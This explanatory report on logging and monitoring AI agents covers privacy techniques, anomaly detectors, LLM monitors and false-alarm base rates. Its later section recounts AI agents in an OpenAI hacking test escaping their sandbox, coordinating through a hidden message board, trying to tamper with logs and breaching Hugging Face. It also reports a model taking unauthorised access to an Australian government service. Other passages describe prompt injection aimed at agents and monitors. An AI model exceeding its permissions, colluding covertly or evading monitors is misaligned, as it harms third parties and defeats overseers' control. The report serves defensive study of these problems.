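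Zero retention also doesn't relieve the deployer of its own duties. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that American courts generally treat prompts, outputs and conversation logs like any other electronic records. A company that has to preserve evidence, for instance because it expects a lawsuit, must keep relevant AI records. These can include records on another company's servers if it can retrieve them. Arguing that chats are ephemeral is unlikely to remove this duty. The firm advises companies to name AI tools in their instructions to preserve evidence and to preserve the relevant account settings.

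So every deletion schedule needs a way to suspend it. Maria's employer might delete full text after 90 days and metadata after a year, but keep flagged runs until somebody closes the investigation. When the customer's lawyer writes, an administrator has to be able to stop deletion of the affected runs that same day, including in the archive and any backups. The administrator should also record who ordered the hold, what it covers and when someone will review it, because if everyone forgets the hold, the data will be kept indefinitely.

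### Testing privacy techniques against an investigation

A company can reduce the harm a log could do without giving up full text entirely. The techniques below differ in how they affect privacy and evidence. A technique leaves enough evidence if an investigator could still establish that the customer's email caused the support agent to send refunds.csv to the outside address.

**Redaction before writing** removes sensitive text before it is logged. It is the best way to handle passwords, access keys and card security codes, because an investigator almost never needs the secret itself. The log can keep an identifier for the key so that the company knows which one to cancel.

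Redacting personal data is riskier. A program that replaces every email address with a marker would remove the attacker's address from both the customer's email and the mail tool's arguments. The investigator could no longer see that the addresses matched, which was the strongest evidence that the email caused the leak. If the software removes the address before writing the log, nobody can restore it later. Redaction programs also miss some personal data, such as a description of a patient's job and village that identifies her.

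Redaction can go too far, as it did in OpenAI's sample. The News Plaintiffs report that an AI tool made over 19 billion redactions in the version OpenAI handed over in December 2025. Judge Wang put this at more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI had described its redactions as intentionally robust, but in January it produced a version with fewer of them, which it could do because it still had the originals. A company that redacts logs before storing them can't recover the removed text, so it should first test its redaction program on a staged incident to see whether an investigator can still solve it.

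**Pseudonyms** replace an identity with a consistent substitute. Maria might appear as "user 4471" throughout the log, while a separate table that very few people can open links the number to her name. An analyst can follow her six records and notice unusual behaviour without knowing who she is. If the investigation requires her name, an authorised person can look it up. A consistent substitute for the attacker's address would also preserve the match that redaction destroyed.

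Replacing users' identities with numbers preserves the evidence well, but the privacy gain is modest. The text of a conversation can still reveal a name, an employer or a rare illness. The GDPR also treats the records as personal data as long as the company can reverse the substitution. Some companies change the numbers every month to make long-term tracking harder. This also hides slow attacks, because an employee who copies a few files each month will look like twelve different people over a year.

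**Field encryption with key destruction** keeps the full text but encrypts it under a separate key for each run. The company deletes the text by destroying the key. This works even for backups and append-only storage, where erasing one record is difficult or impossible. Hash chains also remain valid if they cover the encrypted text.

An authorised investigator can read everything until the key is deleted, after which only the unencrypted fields remain. The logging software can use public-key encryption, which lets it encrypt new records without being able to decrypt old ones. An intruder who takes over the agent's server then can't read past transcripts, provided the private keys are kept on another system.

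When logged data is erased by destroying its encryption key, the difficult decision is how much each key should cover. With one key per run, erasing a customer's data would also erase the user's request and the agent's answer. Separate keys for each source avoid this, but a single retrieved spreadsheet may contain data on 4,000 customers, and destroying its key would erase all of it. A legal hold must also stop the destruction of keys, since an encrypted record can't be read without its key.

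If a log stores **hashes in place of content**, an investigator needs an exact copy of the original text to confirm what the agent read. If the customer's email is still in the inbox, the investigator can hash it, compare the result with the log, and prove that the agent read this version. If somebody has deleted the email, the investigator can't recover the hidden instruction from the hash. A copy with even one extra space doesn't help either, because its hash is different. In Maria's case, hashes would work well for refunds.csv, because the company has dated backups of it, and badly for an email from a stranger.

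Hashing doesn't always protect privacy. If there are few enough possible values, an attacker can hash them all and look for a match. A computer that tries a billion values a second would get through all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the attacker doesn't get the key.

**Aggregate analysis** keeps totals and discards the individual records. The retailer could store how many emails with attachments each agent sent per day, or how many conversations concerned late deliveries. A jump from 3 such emails to 300 would be visible, but the theft of one file would not, and investigators could not reconstruct Maria's task from daily totals. Totals can still expose people in small groups, since a count of one in a department with two employees provides little anonymity. Aggregates are most useful for long-term trends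 after the company has deleted the full text.

**Logged access** leaves the content unchanged, so investigators can still read all of it, and records who opens it and why. An employee who might otherwise look up a neighbour's chats has to enter a case number and may have to explain it. OpenAI's separate store for preserved chats relied on this kind of control. Logged access discourages insiders but does little against an outsider who finds an unprotected way into the database, as Wiz researchers did at DeepSeek, because the outsider bypasses the form where users enter a reason.

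| Technique | Could an investigator still explain Maria's incident? | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before writing | Yes for passwords and keys; perhaps not if it removes addresses or instructions | Whatever the program misses |
| Pseudonyms | Yes, with access to the separate table | Identifying details in the text |
| Encryption with key destruction | Fully before destruction; afterwards only from unencrypted fields | Everything, if someone steals the keys |
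| Hashes in place of content | Only if the original text survives elsewhere | Short or predictable values |
| Aggregate analysis | No | People in very small groups |
| Logged access | Yes | Everything, if someone gets around the access system |

Most companies will need to combine approaches. For the support agent, it would be reasonable to redact passwords and card codes before writing the logs, keep pseudonymous metadata on the searchable platform, and put the encrypted text in cheap storage for 90 days with every access logged. The searchable part would be small, and a break-in there would expose no emails. An investigator with approval could read Maria's whole task, including the white type, during those 90 days.

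After that, the metadata would still show that the agent read message 8841 and then sent a particular version of refunds.csv to an outside address. If the retailer kept the original email longer than the log, a hash of the message could prove it was the one the agent had read. Otherwise, investigators would have to infer the cause. Whether 90 days is long enough depends mostly on how quickly somebody notices the leak.

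## Detecting anomalies in the records

The retailer's agents complete far more tasks each day than its staff could review, so software has to choose which runs a person should look at. Fixed rules cost almost nothing per run, while a language model that reads whole transcripts can cost more than the rest of the logging. Statistical baselines and trained detectors fall in between.

### Fixed rules

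A fixed rule compares fields in a record, usually a tool's name, arguments and destination, with conditions written in advance, and returns either a match or nothing. Rules can also cover several records. Zhang and colleagues use sequence rules that match when, for example, sensitive data enters an agent's context and a later action sends data out.

Axelsson calls this approach signature detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It finds known attacks quickly but has difficulty with new ones, and somebody has to keep the list up to date. In the email example, a rule against sending files from the finance folder to outside addresses would catch the leak of refunds.csv if somebody had written the rule before the attack. A broader rule against all outgoing attachments would also catch the leak, but it would flag every invoice the agent sends to a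 customer.

### Statistical baselines

A statistical baseline describes an agent's usual activity, such as how many emails it sends per hour, how long it waits between calls, or the order in which it tends to call tools. It scores new activity by how far it departs from that pattern.

For a simple count x with a past average μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose the support agent sends an average of 40 attachments a day, with a standard deviation of 8. A day with 100 attachments is 7.5 standard deviations above the average, which would set off almost any alarm. One extra attachment adds only 0.125 standard deviations, so monitoring the daily count would not reveal the theft of refunds.csv. The order of the calls wouldn't help much either, because a support agent routinely reads an email and then sends one.

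Baselines can find attacks that nobody has described yet, and Axelsson notes that they could detect the abuse of legitimate privileges, which is hard to write as a rule. He also warns that an attacker may gradually train the system to classify illegitimate activity as normal. For example, if an agent copied a few more customer rows each week, a baseline that keeps updating would shift to include the extra copying.

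### Detectors trained on past runs

A trained detector learns from earlier sessions which combinations of features are associated with attacks. Zavrak tested several kinds of detector on 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones (*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, 2026). Each detector received a session's tool calls and returned one score for the whole session.

Zavrak measured the detectors mainly by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A neural network given only metadata (the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from its arguments) reached 0.640. With the text of the arguments and responses, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, the network reached 0.917. A simpler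 method based on decision trees reached 0.975 on the same text, detecting 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagging 7.1% of harmless ones.

This is a strong argument for logging content, since better software couldn't make up for missing content. The attacks in this dataset mostly changed what the tools received and returned, not which tools the agent called. An attack that made an agent call unusual tools would presumably be easier to detect from metadata.

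The neural network found only 36.8% of the sessions where the attacker changed just a tool's arguments, compared with 86.9% of those where both arguments and responses had changed. A trained detector might flag Maria's run because refund data has nothing to do with a late sofa, but the visible signs are a recipient and an attachment, and such detectors tend to miss small changes like these.

Tests can overstate how well these detectors work if the same tasks appear in both training and testing. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, which allowed this overlap, the metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because it had learned to recognise tasks and which of them had been attacked. A company buying a detector should ask whether the vendor tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

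Labelled attacks are also scarce outside research. Zavrak tried training a network on harmless sessions before giving it any labels, but this gave no reliable advantage. *TraceAegis* (2025) instead extracts recurring units of work from an agent's runs and checks whether new runs violate the constraints that normally hold for those units. This suits an agent with a narrow job, such as triage in a clinic, but would probably suit a general assistant less well, because few of its runs resemble each other.

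### Language models that read transcripts

A language model used as a monitor receives some or all of a transcript, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. Its major advantage is that it can compare an action with the request behind it, even if nobody wrote a rule for that action. In Maria's case, it could detect that she asked for a summary but the agent emailed a file. Access to the agent's reasoning can help further, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also found.

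*From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared language models with cheaper tools on logs from ordinary computers. The test had 51 anomalous scenarios and 24 normal ones.

| Monitor | Anomalies found, of 51 | False alarms, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Wazuh, which uses rules | 16 | 1 |
| OpenSearch Anomaly Detection, a statistical tool | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model | 35 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | 45 | 2 |

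The gap in detection is large, although tuning the rules to these scenarios would have narrowed it. The false-alarm results are weak evidence, because with only 24 normal scenarios, a tool that raised no false alarms could still have an actual false-positive rate above 10%.

Language models also transfer better to unfamiliar agents than trained detectors do. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on one collection of agent runs and tested them on another. None did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, although one had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second collection. AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal, reached 0.930 on the second collection without training on either.

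The main drawback of having a language model check every action is cost. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the model used an average of 47,800 tokens per run. At a million runs a day, that is about 48 billion tokens, or $48,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

### Letting rules choose what the language model reads

Zhang and colleagues try to keep most of the language model's accuracy at a fraction of the cost. Rules that take little compute check each action before the agent takes it and select some for inspection. A language model reads each selected action along with the agent's task and recent records, and classifies it as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious classification or three suspicious ones, the software flags the run, blocks the pending action and stops the agent.

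The rules themselves come from another language model. It starts with one rule that selects every action that changes something or sends information out. In each of five rounds, it looks at harmful runs the system missed and harmless ones it flagged, then proposes new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The system keeps a proposal only if it improves

J = TPR − FPR − λ · C/C₀

where TPR is the detection rate, FPR is the false-positive rate, C is the tokens used per run, and C₀ is the tokens used at the start. The researchers set λ to 0.1, so halving the token use is worth as much as five percentage points of detection.

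The data came from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of 356 workplace tasks in which agents use a shell, files, a browser and a chat tool. Simulated coworkers press some of the agents to do unsafe things. Zhang and colleagues replayed published runs by four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the auditor. They kept only the 303 runs that both of the benchmark's judges labelled clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The final test used 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe, on tasks not used for tuning.

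| Set-up | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned rules select actions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules select actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tuning reduced the system's token use and made it perform much better. Compared with checking everything, the tuned system used 69% fewer tokens, but its detection rate was about nine percentage points lower.

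The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the rules skipped the relevant action, for example because a Python call was missing from a keyword list. Two of these five skipped actions were browser clicks that the benchmark recorded by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. Those two misses were failures of logging more than of detection, and recording the button's label might have prevented them. In the other five runs, the language model examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

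The fall in false positives from 11.8% to 5.9% is uncertain because it is a difference of only four runs among the test's 68 safe runs. On a separate validation set with 33 safe runs, tuning doubled the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 24.2%. The researchers attribute the high rate on that set partly to harmless runs that were repeatedly judged suspicious.

The detection rate also includes refusals. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes blocked Claude from assessing a trace because it contained harmful material, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the tuned system caught, 14 were counted only because of a refusal. Without those 14, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating refusals as alarms is sensible, since nearly all of them occurred on unsafe runs. But a refusal comes without an explanation and can have a trivial cause. In one case,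 the provider accepted a trace only after the researchers deleted the word "silently" from a request to take screenshots.

In two simulated multi-agent systems, one attacked from outside and one from within, the method caught all 20 attacks with no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. It used 82% fewer tokens than checking everything in one system and 86% fewer in the other. These tests were easy because the harmless runs contained no legitimate but sensitive operations, such as an administrator deleting an old database. The benchmark is similarly biased, because dropping the runs on which the judges disagreed removed many of the hardest cases.

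### Why most alerts are false

More than half of the runs in that test were unsafe, whereas a company's agents may cause harm in one run out of many thousands, and this difference matters more than any of the detection rates above.

Suppose a company has N runs, a share p of them harmful. A monitor with detection rate t raises ptN true alerts. If its false-positive rate is f, it also raises (1 − p)fN false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the share that are real, which researchers call precision:

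pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If an AI system completes a million runs a day and 10 of them are harmful, a monitor that detects 90% of harmful runs and flags only one harmless run in a thousand will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. For half of them to be real, the monitor can raise only 9 false alerts, which requires a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million.

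| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate barely increases the share of alerts that are real. A monitor that found all 10 harmful runs would still raise 1,000 false alerts. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured for their tuned system, the same company would get about 7 true alerts and 59,000 false ones a day.

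Axelsson calculated the effect of false alarms on conventional intrusion detection, using a hypothetical small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if the system detected every intrusion and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 records, just 66% of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, the share falls to about 2%. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the ability to recognise intrusions, limits what such a system can do.

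He was less sure how many false alarms people can tolerate, because nobody had tested this in computer security. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. He also expected the problem to persist, since faster computers would produce more audit data without a matching rise in intrusions. His prediction has held for AI agents, which can generate dozens of records in a few seconds.

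Published evaluations mostly don't show how well detectors work when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven of them and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None tested the effect of making attacks rarer. AUROC doesn't show this effect either, because it measures how often a detector ranks a harmful run as more suspicious than a harmless one, regardless of how many there are of each. A detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. With 10 attacks in a million runs, it would raise roughly 25,000 false alerts for every true one. AlignmentCheck, which did well on unfamiliar agents, had a precision of 9.6% at the 2% attack rate when it ran on an open model.

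A test of ordinary size cannot show that a monitor is good enough for use when attacks are rare. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n harmless runs, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 9 in a million would take more than 330,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. Few researchers have that many runs, but a large deployer has them in its log. It can run a new monitor over last month's records and count the alerts before anyone has to respond to them.

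The unit also matters when comparing monitors' false alarm rates. A rate of 0.4% per tool call sounds better than 5% per run, but in a run of 100 calls with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%.

### Reviewing in stages

Companies can improve the numbers by having a slower, more careful check examine only what a cheap one has flagged. If the first stage has rates t₁ and f₁, and the second confirms a share t₂ of the harmful runs it receives and f₂ of the harmless ones, the combined rates are

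t = t₁t₂ and f = f₁f₂

Suppose a language model reads the 1,009 alerts from the example and confirms 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. About 9 true alerts and 10 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. At five minutes each, a human could review them in about an hour and a half, compared with 84 hours for the original alerts. The language model also only has to read about a thousand runs instead of a million.

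The second stage's task is harder than its overall accuracy suggests, because the harmless runs it has to rule out are all ones that already looked suspicious. Abbasi and colleagues found that one detector's precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7% depending on the share of such runs in the test. A company therefore has to test the second stage on runs that its own first stage flagged.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for a two-stage check on the actions of the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a language model approves these actions instead of the user. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

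The second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. But on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage therefore cleared about 95% of the false alarms and lost about 11% of the true ones. If a second stage did the same to the 1,009 alerts, 8 true and 47 false ones would be left. One person could review that many, though only about one in seven would be real.

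Each stage misses some harmful runs, and later stages can't recover what an earlier one discarded. If three stages each forward 90% of the harmful runs they receive, only 73% reach the end. So the first stage should flag generously, as Anthropic's does. Sending a small random sample of unflagged runs to the careful reviewer is also worthwhile. The sample will rarely contain a harmful run, but it can expose common failures, such as a tool whose calls the rules never select.

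### New models and new tools

A baseline is useful only while the agent keeps behaving much as it did before, and a deployer can change the underlying model within hours. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) trained detectors on one model's traces to find backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a component, and tested them on five other models. Accuracy averaged 92.7% on the model used for training and 49.2% on the others, which is no better than chance. The highest accuracy on a different model was 54.0%, between two OpenAI models.

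These were different models, and a minor update to one of them would probably harm detection less. But the failure is hard to notice, because a detector that has stopped working may just raise no alerts. Detectors that took into account which model produced each trace reached 90.6%, which is another reason to keep the model's exact name in every record.

New tools cause a similar problem. Abbasi and colleagues measured how well detectors performed as the share of familiar tools in the test fell. When that share dropped below about half, the detectors that had been better became worse than the others. This happened because detectors responded arbitrarily to tools that had never appeared in training. Hiding tool names at random during training largely fixed the problem.

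The retailer could run a new model version on a few thousand ordinary tasks before release and reset its baselines and thresholds from the results. In the first weeks after release, it should rely more on fixed rules, such as a ban on mailing finance files outside the company, because they don't depend on how the model usually behaves.

### Harm spread over several runs

A monitor that scores one run at a time can't detect harm that arises only from a combination of runs. *Magnet* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a login form in one session and for code that sends emails in another. Each request is ordinary, but the user could combine the results to steal passwords.

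Magnet has a language model read each session and mark which items on an expert's list of capabilities the assistant supplied. The system records the results as a row of ones and zeros and accumulates these rows for each user. The monitor can then respond to the accumulated rows without rereading every session. But many honest web developers also need a login form and code that sends emails, so the list has to contain combinations that are rare in normal work.

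A single language model that reads the entire log can still miss attacks spread across sessions. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), such a model found 5 of 12 attacks that were invisible in single sessions. When most sessions looked like authorised work, it tended to treat the log as a series of routine tasks with a few oddities. It flagged none of the harmless scenarios in one group but 21.4% of those in a harder group. The paper proposes keeping only the most surprising sessions in a small buffer for the model to read, and claims that routine sessions then cannot dilute the evidence of an attack. That holds only if the harmful sessions are surprising enough to enter the buffer, and in this kind of attack they may not be.

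An attacker can also use several accounts, so adding up the evidence for each user isn't enough. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough weak signals, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than monitors that read one conversation at a time, and added almost no delay to 99% of requests.

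The advantage shrank as the volume of harmless traffic grew, which is the base-rate problem again. The simulations had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so they don't show how well the method would work at 100,000 to one.

### Instructions aimed at the monitor

Unlike a conventional monitor, a language model might be persuaded not to raise an alert. The customer's email could have contained a second hidden sentence, addressed to any software checking the agent's work, stating that the retailer had approved the transfer. A monitor given the whole transcript would process that sentence along with the rest.

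Anthropic's blocking check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results, where hostile instructions usually arrive, and the agent's own prose, which might contain a persuasive excuse. In Maria's case, the check would receive a request for a summary and an attempt to mail refunds.csv to a stranger, and it could detect the mismatch without the email. Anthropic also found that including the withheld text made the check worse at spotting agents that had overstepped.

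The drawback is that the monitor can't trace where information came from. If the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. It also can't detect that a tool returned false information, which was one of the attacks in Zavrak's data.

A separate system can read the untrusted text. Anthropic runs a program that scans tool results for signs of injection and adds a warning before the agent receives them. Zavrak's decision trees could also do this because they turn text into a score and cannot follow instructions. But Zavrak's software cut each text off after 512 characters, so it would have missed an instruction at the end of a long complaint.

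### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can run before an action, when it can still stop the email, or afterwards, when the whole run is available. Zavrak's detector works only on finished sessions, because it needs all the calls before it can score them. Abbasi and colleagues likewise count hijacked sessions that a reviewer would identify later, not hijackings that anyone prevented. With this kind of monitoring, Maria's employer would learn of the leak after the customers' data had gone, though perhaps soon enough to warn them.

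A blocking check delays the agent and has to decide on incomplete evidence. Anthropic limits the delay by using fixed rules to allow actions such as reading and searching files, as well as edits inside the user's project, so that a language model checks only the remaining actions. This is reasonable for a coding agent whose edits are easy to undo, but it means that opening a confidential file never triggers the model's check by itself, and the protection comes only when the agent tries to send the file somewhere.

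False positives are much less disruptive at this point than in an alert queue. When Anthropic's check blocks something, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. A human steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a million tool calls would lead to about 4,000 unnecessary retries, which is tolerable, whereas 4,000 unnecessary alerts would overwhelm a security team.

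Asking a human to approve each action is a weak alternative to automated checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Midway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

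Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and testers working on someone else's code have less reason to be careful than engineers working on a live system. The decline over a session is still believable, because users approve 97% of such requests in normal use. This decline also affects how an investigator should read the log. An entry recording Maria's approval of an email shows that she clicked a button, but if it was her sixtieth request that morning, the entry is weak evidence that she looked at the recipient.

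In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. When Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

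Later review can find some of these cases because there is more time and more evidence. It can take into account the tool results, what happened next and other runs from the same week. It can also use knowledge gained since the records were made. If the retailer discovers in June that an attacker uses white type, it can search every email its agents have read since March, as long as it has kept the text. The search should include the blocking check's decisions, because a run in which the agent tried four blocked routes before finding one that worked is worth reading even though no single step raised an alert.

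## Why recorded incidents go unnoticed

A monitor helps only if it runs on the right records and somebody acts on its alerts. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 even though OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour in late May, in late June and six days before the break-in. Investigators could later date many of the agents' actions to the minute, so missing logs explain little of what went wrong.

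### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in software. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that caused most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. It relied on sandboxes (isolated computers without direct internet access) to contain them. The agents could still reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

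Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents used Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one container to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

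Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned only a week after the event that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### What OpenAI's staff saw

Around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team concluded or whom it told.

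On 26 June, agents took over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program probes a network for services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

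The agents overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders of detection and response did not know about it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

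OpenAI's chronology contains no alert for the intrusion. The next alert came on 19 July, when the security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's access roles, which was part of a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, staff investigating that alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI found the lead to Hugging Face in its own records, but it needed Hugging Face's findings to establish the connection.

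### Where each signal was lost

An event can go unnoticed because the system doesn't record it, nobody reads the record, a reader misjudges it, or what the reader learned never reaches the person who needs it. The table below classifies OpenAI's signals by these four causes. This classification is an interpretation, not OpenAI's own.

| Date | What the records or staff could show | What happened | Step that failed |
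|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board; forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board | Not passed on |
| 26 June | Two new administrator accounts | Responders found the compromise on 5 July | Recorded but not read |
| 27 June | A port sweep, the message board and a route into the network | On-call staff let the test continue | Flagged but misjudged, then not passed on |
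| 5 July | An administrator-level compromise | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing two days later | Flagged but misjudged |
| 8 to 13 July | The agents' reasoning and actions during the intrusion | OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on these tests | Recorded but not read |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving Artifactory's access roles | OpenAI began stopping the test and found the link a day later | None, but the breach was over |

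Missing records are the least important reason that incidents went unnoticed. Some agents tried to tamper with their own outputs and message logs, but OpenAI observed no attempt that changed the logs that reach its graders and monitors. The closest thing to a recording failure was that many runs shared a credential for Artifactory, so a record naming only that account would not identify which agent had left a message. OpenAI also plans to set a common baseline for monitoring access, networks and cloud controls, and to add more sensors to individual machines, which suggests that its coverage had been uneven.

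Failures to read the records lasted longer. The administrator accounts existed for nine days before responders found the compromise, and nobody looked until there was an outage. The reasoning monitors might have caught the agents sooner, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The monitors covered many of the company's large training runs and most of its internal coding work, so the tests with the fewest safeguards were monitored less than ordinary programming.

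The decision of 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to explain, because the responders had most of the important facts. They may have allowed it because a port sweep can look like an agent doing its job in a hacking test, but OpenAI gives no reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI employees. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the staff underestimated the danger or felt they had no authority to stop the run. Better training might help staff recognize danger but would do little about a perceived lack of authority.

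The alerts also reached people one at a time. OpenAI argues that for models that work for hours or days, monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to track the intent behind a whole run, and the same applies to alerts. A port sweep, an overloaded server and an unknown administrator account each have an innocent explanation, but one that covered all three and the sighting in May would have been much harder to find.

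Organisational boundaries may have made this worse. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. The response of 5 July fits the same pattern. Responders closed a hole in a server, as a security team should, but the agents still had the same tasks and reasons to look for another hole.

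### What the review system would have flagged

OpenAI later ran its auto-review system, which had not been used during the tests, on a set of rollouts (records of an agent's attempt at a task) from the incident. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, this system uses a second model to examine tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout that OpenAI tried.

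This is good evidence that the records contained enough to raise an alarm, because the reviewer saw only the recorded runs. It is weaker evidence that the system would have worked in practice. OpenAI doesn't say how many rollouts there were, how it chose them, or how many harmless actions the system would have flagged. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a reviewer that flags all hacking would also flag agents that stayed within the rules. OpenAI says its production safeguards against dangerous cyber tasks would have flagged ExploitGym answers as unsafe, but that wouldn't help a responder identify which hacking agent had left the sandbox.

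OpenAI has since replayed the incident through its newer monitors. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. It is unclear which escape OpenAI is counting from. In its August chronology, agents reached the internet about 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed any secrets, so it is probably counting from a later escape, on the night of 9 July. If so, the replay doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the signals in May and June, when OpenAI had far more time to act.

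OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check of it. In its review of past runs, the company also improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. The monitor therefore ought to recognise the incident in a replay, but it would not have had this advantage in July.

### How long other incidents took to surface

In June, an experimental OpenAI model in training had to find how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. Smartmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that when the model couldn't find the figure, it gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, ran commands and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model didn't reach patient records. The company published an apology on 28 September and acknowledged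 it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner. On 4 October, the list of affected Australian institutions grew from four to five.

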